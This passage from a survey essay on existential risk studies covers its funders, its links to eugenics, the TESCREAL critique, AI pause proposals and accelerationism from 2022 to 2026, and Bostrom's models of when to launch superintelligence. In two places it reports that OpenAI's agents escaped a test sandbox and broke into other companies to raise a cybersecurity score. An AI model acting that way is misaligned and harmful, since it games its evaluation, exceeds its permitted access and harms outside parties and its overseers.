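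They also share funders. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists these funders' payments, drawing on Gebru and Torres's paper. The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. He also invested early in the AI company DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis approached him after the institute's 2010 conference. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Cambridge centre, also invested early in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised soon after its founding.

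These payments show that people worried about AI helped build the companies developing it, but not that the funders wanted posthumans, since an investor might want profits, influence over safety, or both. Much larger sums came later from companies such as Microsoft, which reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but thinks profit is only part of the explanation. This view is more plausible for the early years, when AGI looked like a poor investment, than for the years after ChatGPT.

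The seven movements in the TESCREAL label overlap, so listing them separately makes the pattern look more striking than it is. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism "just variations of transhumanism". Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. Someone who belongs to several of these groups may therefore hold only one or two distinct views.

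Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in that article, as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets and cares about future generations could meet the second, looser definition without any interest in AGI or posthumans.

### From Galton to the AI companies

Gebru and Torres start their history of eugenics with Darwin's cousin Francis Galton. He argued in 1869 that carefully chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Governments later used force to stop people they considered unfit from having children. California sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

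Julian Huxley is a link between the eugenics movement and transhumanism. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, shortly after he published his essay "Transhumanism". Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics from the late 1980s, in which new genetic technologies would let individuals choose enhancements. They place the Extropians in this wave, and trace the founders and funders of several AI companies to communities that grew out of the Extropians' circle.

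Huxley belonged to the eugenics movement, so his connection to it is clear. The later Extropians shared the word "transhumanism" and some hopes with him, but they may have claimed him as a forerunner after forming their own views. The evidence linking the Extropians to the AI companies is mostly of acquaintances and money. Eugenic ideas could have spread through these ties, but showing that they did requires evidence from each group's own writing.

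### What Huxley and Haldane believed

Huxley told the Eugenics Society in a 1936 lecture that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it widely adopted eugenics. The University of Fribourg describes him as an unwavering promoter of eugenics even after the Second World War. He also opposed Nazi race theory and in 1935 co-wrote *We Europeans*, which attacked the idea that European nations were biological races.

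J. B. S. Haldane's position is harder to classify. In *Daedalus*, his imagined undergraduate historian credits the growth of babies outside the womb with saving civilisation from the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". In the same essay, Haldane mocked the idea of a eugenics official choosing people's partners. He later argued against compulsory sterilisation. In 1939 he and Huxley signed a statement by leading geneticists that nobody could fairly compare people's inherited abilities while living conditions were so unequal. The statement still favoured improving human heredity by voluntary means.

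Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020), a history of how people discovered that humanity could die out, includes Haldane but never uses the word "eugenics", an omission Harper complains about. Moynihan refers instead to the "daring task" of redirecting evolution. Harper argues that British eugenicists were preoccupied with human extinction, and cites the physician Caleb Saleeby, who declared in 1909 that eugenics was "going to save the world". By the 1920s the president of the Eugenics Society, Leonard Darwin, was warning that biological decay would bring down civilisation.

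This is a serious omission from a history of ideas about extinction. But many of Harper's examples concern the decline of civilisation, a class or a nation rather than the death of everyone. They fit the "loss of prospects" half of the definition of existential risk better than the extinction half. A eugenicist who feared that humanity would survive in a degraded form was worried about what Bostrom would later call a "crunch".

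Harper doesn't accuse present researchers of wanting to repeat this history. He calls it "rather hyperbolic" of Torres to claim that Bostrom's philosophy has all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. But he notes that many early eugenicists had admirable aims, and that some saw their work as part of a struggle against inequality. He thinks this gives people who plan humanity's future reason to be suspicious of their own good intentions.

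### Bostrom's list and his email

Bostrom's 2002 paper has a short entry on "dysgenic" pressures, a term for selection that makes a population's inherited traits worse. The entry is listed under crunches, scenarios in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Bostrom wrote that an advanced society might need enough "intellectually talented individuals", and that people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to be having fewer children in some places. If this continued for long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into a more fertile and "less brainy" species.

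Torres quotes this passage as evidence of eugenic thinking, but stops before the part where Bostrom plays down the danger. Bostrom says that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health, and that natural evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. The entry doesn't mention race. Still, one of his reasons for not treating the danger as urgent was genetic selection by parents, which Gebru and Torres consider part of the second wave of eugenics.

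Bostrom's 1996 email is much more plainly racist. In a discussion on the Extropians' list about offensive ways of speaking, he gave the example of a crude sentence claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* reports that he added that he did not dislike Black people, that he might be wrong about the facts, and that most listeners would think the sentence expressed hatred. He illustrated the last point with a racial slur.

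Torres found the email while working on articles about longtermism and eugenics. Bostrom had heard that somebody was searching the archive, and published the email himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he "completely" repudiated it and said that it had never accurately represented his views and that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and left the question to others.

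Many readers felt that last answer spoiled the apology. One person wrote in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Bostrom might still hold the old views to some degree and seemed mainly to be limiting the damage. A Black student told *Cherwell* she was terrified that someone who could have taught her would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent.

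Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. The Faculty of Philosophy rejected both the views and the language. The investigation ended in August 2023. According to the outcome quoted on Bostrom's website, the university did not consider him "to be a racist" and thought his apology was sincere.

The email is strong evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write in 1996. He does not appear to have been an isolated case, since other leading members of the list ranked races by intelligence, and some worried that the press would call the movement racist. But none of this affects the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, which makes no claim about race or inherited intelligence.

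### Genocide below the threshold

The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods see bias in the field's central definition. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their short book *Calamity Theory* (2021), they object that Bostrom counts a risk as existential only if it threatens the whole species. Under that definition, the complete destruction of a people is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes genocide as "local" and "terminal", and gives the destruction of several Native American nations as an example.

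Schuster and Woods connect this definition to how researchers describe past dangers. Bostrom dates human-made existential risk from the first nuclear weapons. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural breakdown. Researchers who treat such disasters as unprecedented are likely to overlook what the survivors learned. Schuster and Woods also cite a graph of world population in Bostrom's 2013 paper, where he remarks that the Holocaust and two world wars hardly show.

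Setting a threshold for existential risk does not necessarily belittle the harms that fall below it. A doctor can study fatal diseases without denying that other diseases hurt, and Bostrom called genocides tragic. The threshold affects priorities when it is combined with the number of future people. Suppose one programme would certainly prevent a genocide of ten million people, and another would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the second programme saves 8,000 lives on average, so preventing the genocide is far better. With the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate, the second programme saves 10¹⁰ lives on average and looks a thousand times better than the first.

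Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide fits Bostrom's definition, because those who commit it want to remove a way of being human from the Earth forever. This stretches the definition, since humanity's other prospects remain, but Ord's argument from uniqueness gives their argument some support. If extinction would be especially bad because humanity may exist nowhere else in the universe, the loss of a people is especially bad for a similar reason, because its language and way of life exist nowhere else.

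Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that about 55 million Indigenous people died, mostly from disease, in the century or so after Europeans reached the Americas. That was roughly a tenth of the world's population, which is the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Researchers could therefore study colonisation alongside the Black Death without changing their definitions.

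Bostrom had complained in 2013 that Scopus, an academic database, contained about 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 with more terms, and also searched JSTOR, a database with more work from the humanities:

| Search term | Results in Scopus | Results in JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| Dung beetles | 2,103 | not given |
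| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |

Bostrom's comparison still held by his own measure. Papers on the beetles had outnumbered papers on human extinction by about 18 to 1, and the ratio was now 21 to 1. The JSTOR figure for human extinction is probably far too high, because a full-text search can match any article that contains both words. Schuster and Woods admit that "extinction" also has an unrelated meaning in psychology, which inflates the results further.

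The count for genocide, 7,166 papers, is more useful because genocide scholars study how governments organise mass killing, why bystanders allow it and how survivors rebuild. Someone estimating the risk from a totalitarian state, or the chance that survivors of a nuclear war would recover, needs this evidence. The count doesn't refute Bostrom's claim that few people studied human extinction, because genocide scholars do not usually study how everyone might die.

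Torres's past complicates the dispute, because Schuster and Woods use one of Torres's earlier definitions as an example of the thinking they oppose. Torres defined an existential risk as a threat to humanity's ability to turn its "cosmic endowment" into astronomical amounts of value.

### A Trojan horse?

Gleiberman (2023) calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp. She argues that transhumanists made their programme respectable by presenting it as an extension of humanitarian aid.

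Gleiberman's best evidence is a 2002 strategy document by the transhumanist James Hughes. He advised the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action that would make new technologies safe and available to everyone. Gleiberman says transhumanists then appealed to donors in two ways. Some said their technologies would save lives. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to stop ageing, argued that age-related causes kill more than 100,000 people a day, so a cure would save more lives than any other work. Others, including Bostrom, stressed the danger that the same technologies could destroy humanity. Gleiberman calls this tactic inoculation, because admitting a project's flaws early can protect it from later attack.

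Hughes's document shows that at least one leading transhumanist wanted to rebrand the movement, but not that the people who warned of extinction were following a strategy. Yudkowsky's institute set out to build superintelligence and now wants an international halt, which would be a strange result for a campaign to promote the technology.

Gleiberman also finds that effective altruists' long-term projects resemble the Extropians' old list. Both include space settlement, AI, prediction markets and refuges. This is good evidence of influence, but the Trojan horse theory requires concealment, and Bostrom published his transhumanist essays openly. The theory is also hard to test, because a critic can treat any grant for malaria nets as part of the concealment.

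### What defenders answer

An idea's origin does not make it false. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and Ronald Fisher, who hoped eugenics could stop civilisations from decaying, created much of modern statistics. Opponents of eugenics still use both men's methods. The case for protecting humanity's future also has origins outside transhumanism, in Sagan's campaign for disarmament and Parfit's moral philosophy.

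Critics can still use an idea's history to decide what to look for. If eugenicists judged humanity's prospects by its average intelligence, it makes sense to check whether later writers do the same. But that assumption counts against a later text only if the text itself makes it.

The movements also disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky thinks that companies must stop developing advanced AI because it would probably kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen, who has called himself a TESCREAList, thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that both men assume, among other things, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. The label helps outsiders notice these assumptions, much as "liberal democracy" describes what Republicans and Democrats have in common. But it doesn't help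 much in predicting whether someone wants to speed up AI or stop it. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on that question.

Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The same is true of many existential risk researchers, especially those who study food supplies, volcanoes or climate change. Globaia's guide, which is sympathetic to Gebru and Torres, also warns that many people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies.

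Defenders also distinguish voluntary enhancement from state eugenics. The moral difference is great, because California's victims had no choice. In his apology, Bostrom said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice, including some genetic enhancements. In the United States and Britain, parents who use IVF can already have embryos screened.

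Gebru and Torres know the difference between the wide and narrow senses of "eugenics", and they did not invent the wide one. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended "liberal eugenics" in 2004. But it is a mistake to classify embryo screening as eugenics in the wide sense and then rely on the narrow sense to condemn it. Critics of screening need a separate argument. For example, if most parents selected for high test scores, others might feel they had to do the same, and people born with disabilities might get less support.

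### Criticisms that need no ancestry

Some of the critics' points do not depend on any link to Galton or Huxley. Researchers have to decide whether to set the threshold for existential catastrophe at the whole species. A rule based only on the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe gives no weight to a genocide unless it changes that chance. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a loss of potential. An author who measures humanity's prospects by intelligence has to explain why kindness or political freedom should matter less.

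Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, reported that leading effective altruists tested a system for scoring members of their community. Members would lose points for having an IQ below 120 or for working on global poverty or climate change, and would gain points for working on AI safety or other longtermist causes. The test is direct evidence of what some organisers valued, though not proof of a settled policy.

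*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers who study the present harms of AI think wealthy people worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI disasters that would affect them. This is a guess about motives, and poor people would die in an extinction too. But the background of the people who set priorities can still affect which harms they notice, and surveys could test whether it does.

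Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) questions the feasibility of techno-utopian goals rather than their origins. Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that technology billionaires justify their power with promises of superintelligence, immortality and space settlement that have little scientific support. He points out that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better place to live than Mars. If he is right about space, Bostrom's largest population estimates no longer hold, but the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth is unaffected. His doubts about superintelligence have become harder to defend since he wrote the book, because AI systems have improved so quickly.

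The artist and researcher Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a conference paper he released as a preprint in February 2026, that existential risk studies supports the worldview and ambitions of the technology industry. He draws much of his case from Cremer and Kemp and from Schuster and Woods, so it does not independently support theirs. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine might seek power as a means to almost any goal. Grba's objection that software would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose does not address this argument. Grba does acknowledge that the field is not monolithic, which many users of the TESCREAL label forget.

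*Whose Safety?* (November 2026) builds on Gebru and Torres and on the Caribbean theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the supposedly universal idea of "Man" leaves out Black people. It applies this criticism to the conditions under which AI companies must act on a risk, and finds that those conditions omit harms to Black and other marginalised people. Anyone can test this claim by reading the companies' rules. A company might answer that a separate policy covers discrimination, and critics could then ask whether that policy ever requires the company to delay a product.

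## Advanced AI and the choice between stopping and building, 2022–2026

Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that existential risk researchers feared AI more than any other technology but rarely proposed stopping it. They suspected the reason was the field's hopes for a technological future. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, companies and governments have had to say whether anyone should build more powerful systems, and their answers have tested this suspicion.

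### What people have asked for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the first prominent call for a pause, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Other AI research could continue. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched his own AI company that July.

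Another proposal came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a team at Bostrom's Oxford institute. Its paper *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop the relevant work and tell its competitors, who would then stop similar work until everyone had adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

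Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 letter, because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In an article for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded to build superintelligence, announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

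Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they want nations to ban advanced AI, its supporting computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Their treaty would have no end date. Bostrom adds that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Bostrom opposes their proposal, but his reading is consistent with Yudkowsky's long-held view that people should be made more intelligent first, which Vinge also argued in 1993.

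The Future of Life Institute organised a second statement in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The one-sentence statement leaves open how governments would enforce the ban. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

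By 2026 some people inside the companies were worried too. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

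A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to work with other countries to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). These tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and its signatories disagree about what should happen next (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

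Yudkowsky is the clearest counterexample to Cremer and Kemp's suspicion. He has wanted a posthuman future since he was a teenager, and he now supports the strictest ban. The field's goals therefore do not prevent people from recommending a halt. The July 2026 letter is much weaker evidence, since its signatories asked for the ability to slow down and most of them went on building.

### Why a long halt fits the founding argument

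Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* gives a total utilitarian a reason to accept long delays for safety. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how quickly the danger falls and what else might go wrong during the delay.

Suppose that a superintelligence built today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research reduces this risk by a tenth, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Suppose also that a successful launch would secure a future of a billion years. If humanity faced no other dangers, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of that future. A total utilitarian should therefore wait about 170 years, until another year of research would remove less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of everyone being killed.

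Existential risks other than AI shorten the time a total utilitarian should wait before building superintelligence. Ord's estimates imply that these risks total roughly 7% over the next century. If a well-behaved superintelligence would remove them, each year of delay adds about 0.07 percentage points of risk. The total utilitarian should then build it once another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by less than that amount, which happens after about 40 years.

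Apart from Ord's estimates, these numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with the pace of research. If safety work achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait. If people could study the problem properly only by building more advanced systems, a halt might slow the research it was meant to allow. But under a fairly wide range of assumptions, someone who wants posthumans to spread through space should support a much longer moratorium than the six months proposed in the 2023 letter.

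The founding argument is much less compatible with a halt that never ends. Bostrom would class permanent renunciation as stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe. The 2023 letter avoids this problem by describing a flourishing future with AI once developers have made it safe. The October 2025 statement is more ambiguous. It doesn't say whether humanity should eventually build superintelligence, so people who disagree about that could both sign it. If the public never agreed to superintelligence, the prohibition would never end. A transhumanist who signed would see this as a terrible loss, while a signatory who hopes for a billion quiet years on Earth might be delighted.

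The recent proposals address only part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint. Longtermists and transhumanists have recommended a halt, and some have considerably damaged their standing with AI companies by campaigning for one. But few have recommended giving up superintelligence for good, as Joy proposed in 2000 for the most dangerous technologies.

### Builders who share the field's fears

Many people who feared AI chose to build it. Donors and investors from the field's circles helped to fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The field's influence went beyond money. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few people took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoyed the irony and may have exaggerated, but if he was right, some readers of Yudkowsky's warnings decided to build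 AGI themselves.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, belonged to the same network. He advised Open Philanthropy on AI while he worked at OpenAI, and he co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on companies to slow down. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he argues that its capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

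He proposed three steps for pacing AI development, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

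Amodei's position is close to what Cremer and Kemp would have predicted. He wants to slow AI development in order to reach its benefits safely, but he opposes stopping it because he thinks humanity would lose those benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first. Drexler said much the same about nanotechnology in 1986, including that the democracies should keep their lead. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation, which will be hard to do together.

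A halt that everyone was certain to obey would remove one of Amodei's two reasons for building, the fear of authoritarian rivals, but people would still go without the cures. Those cures matter a great deal to people who are ill now, even if a few decades without them would hardly matter by the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. His hurry seems to come more from concern for living people than from a wish to settle galaxies, though he has not said how long he would wait under a perfectly reliable agreement.

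Financial interest is a simpler explanation for part of this. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares to the public, and that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to expand. A chief executive with no opinion about posthumans would also prefer a slower race to a ban on the company's product. Since people in the field founded, funded and joined these companies, it's hard to separate their ideals from their financial interests based on their recommendations.

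The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted more than Amodei did. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) about a week before his essay, they called on all the leading laboratories to set up an agreed framework for pacing immediately, and to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. Altman and Musk supported Amodei, but the governments he needed did not. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

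Amodei returned to the subject in November 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people train, test and restrain AI. The essay proposes a minimum set of principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful management can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic encourages a race to superintelligence by taking part in one, even if its good example raises standards elsewhere.

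They disagree mostly about how hard it is to control a system much more intelligent than its makers. If careful engineering is enough, a year or two could make a large difference. But if nobody yet knows how to do it, companies might take more care during those two years and still build a system they can't control.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists want people to build AI as fast as possible. The movement began on social media in 2022, and its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its members describe life and intelligence as processes that capture ever more energy, and they hope civilisation will spread through space. Most of this vision would be familiar to the Extropians and to many longtermists.

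They favor the opposite policy to the longtermists because they make different assumptions about danger. Most think that an AI catastrophe is unlikely and that engineers will learn to make AI safe by building it. They fear that any authority strong enough to stop AI would be a tyranny. Some don't mind if machines eventually replace humans, so they would not count that as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the replacement of humans by successors need not be a catastrophe either, unless those successors are machines that enjoy nothing.

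*Astronomical Waste* already contained the case for haste. Bostrom put safety ahead of speed only because safety protects the whole future, so if waiting doesn't make anyone safer, only the harm of delay is left to consider. Longtermists and accelerationists could therefore agree completely about the value of the future and still give a government opposite advice.

The investor Marc Andreessen based his case for building AI on people alive today. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was held back. It also lists "existential risk" among the ideas that Andreessen blames for demoralising society. Vitalik Buterin, a donor to the Future of Life Institute, answered with "d/acc", short for defensive accelerationism. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, which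 is close to the first half of Bostrom's differential technological development.

Accelerationists are right that delay does harm, since people die while they wait for medicine. But their position depends much more on the claim that waiting brings no safety, for which they have offered little evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies without anyone telling them to. This suggests that developers have something to learn before they deploy stronger agents, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

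### Bostrom's surgery

In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom considers how soon people now alive should want superintelligence. He leaves out future generations, whose numbers had dominated his argument in 2003. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering risky surgery. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease will also be fatal if left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

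He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

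which means that *x* must be below about 97%. If medicine improved much less, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%.

The next model is more realistic because it lets people delay the launch for safety research. Each year before the launch, 2.5% of the population dies, and research reduces the risk of disaster by a constant fraction. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more people than die of ordinary causes that year. The table shows how long people should wait at three starting levels of risk. The last column, calculated from Bostrom's formula, gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

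| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

The 19% in the middle row is the risk at which there is nothing more to gain by waiting. At that level, another year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived a launch at the start of it, so waiting also causes a loss of about 2%.

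Bostrom then changes the assumptions. With a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people care 3% less about each later year of life, the best wait rises to 11.3 years, because a very long life is worth less to them now. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, it rises to 8.4. These differences are fairly small, but in other cases they are large. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, for example, the preference for earlier years alone changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

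In a later version of the model, research goes fastest just after developers have an AGI they could deploy, because they can then test the real system. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for a few months or years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a pause could easily go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to secret or military projects, and faster chips could accumulate during a ban, causing progress to jump when it was lifted. A temporary moratorium might also become permanent. He prefers that a leading company pause by giving up part of its lead, since that kind of pause ends when competitors catch up.

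The 97% limit has attracted the most criticism, and it shows the weakness of counting only average years of life. In the simple model, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would look about as good as no launch. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, so he adds risk aversion in the later models. More basically, people care about things besides their own lifespan, such as their grandchildren or the survival of their culture. The model also assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone as soon as the launch succeeds, although billions of people still can't get many existing treatments.

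Bostrom doesn't claim that the paper's view is the whole of ethics. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted for online discussion, he says he had planned to analyse future generations too but left them out to keep the text from growing even longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström classes the paper as accelerationist and calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. The label fits the paper's advice to hurry towards AGI but not its table, which includes waits of more than a decade for someone who thinks the danger is very high.

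With the same 50% risk and the same pace of research, the total utilitarian in the earlier example waited about 40 years, or 170 if there were no other dangers. People who count only those alive now should wait less than ten years and accept a 19% chance that everyone dies. Cremer and Kemp treat transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism as one approach, but its parts conflict on this question, because the transhumanist hope of a much longer life is a reason to hurry, while the enormous number of future people is a reason to be patient.

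### The belief that AI is inevitable

A person who thinks that nobody can stop AI has no reason to ask for a halt, whatever future they hope for. Cremer and Kemp had accused the field of this kind of technological determinism. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini trace the belief through the history of writing about AGI. They argue that experts disagree about the future of AI largely because they disagree about how technology and history work, and that technical knowledge of today's systems can't settle that deeper disagreement.

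Fisher and Severini call people who expect AGI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", strong if they consider this certain and weak if they consider it likely. Vinge belongs to the strong group because he thought that accelerating progress, self-improving machines and competition would together make the singularity inevitable. Kurzweil supported the same conclusion by arguing that, historically, each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but the next starts from a higher point, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Bostrom is in the weak group because he said that superintelligence would arrive only if development continued and such machines were possible. Even so, Fisher and Severini suspect that some of the older certainty remains in *Superintelligence*.

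Fisher and Severini also argue that the belief can help make itself true. If every company and government thinks that AGI is coming and will give its first owner a decisive advantage, each has a reason to get there first. "Pacing the Frontier" described the same pressure, saying that no company or country wants to slow down alone. But Fisher and Severini interpreted texts and did not measure whether the belief changed what any company did. Companies might race just as hard for profit even without this belief.

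People can also believe that AGI would transform the world without believing that nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky is as convinced as anyone that it would, and he campaigns for a ban because he thinks people can stop it. The employees' letter describes a coordination problem, and people sometimes solve such problems with agreements they can check and enforce. Companies can also pause on their own. Altman said that the July break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A short pause by one worried company is much easier than a treaty, but it would be hard to explain if development continued regardless of what people decided.

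### Warnings and present harms

Other critics think talk of catastrophe does harm even when it leads to no policy, because it draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. After the 2023 pause letter, Gebru and three co-authors objected that its signatories focused on imaginary future machines while companies were already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems.

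Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this argument into steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One step is that warnings increase the hype around AI and so attract investment. Spending on generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused it. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that more investment need not distract from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them. Uuk, at least, has a stake in the answer as an employee of the Future of Life Institute.

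In "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how headlines about AI affect the public's worries. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Everyone then rated how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

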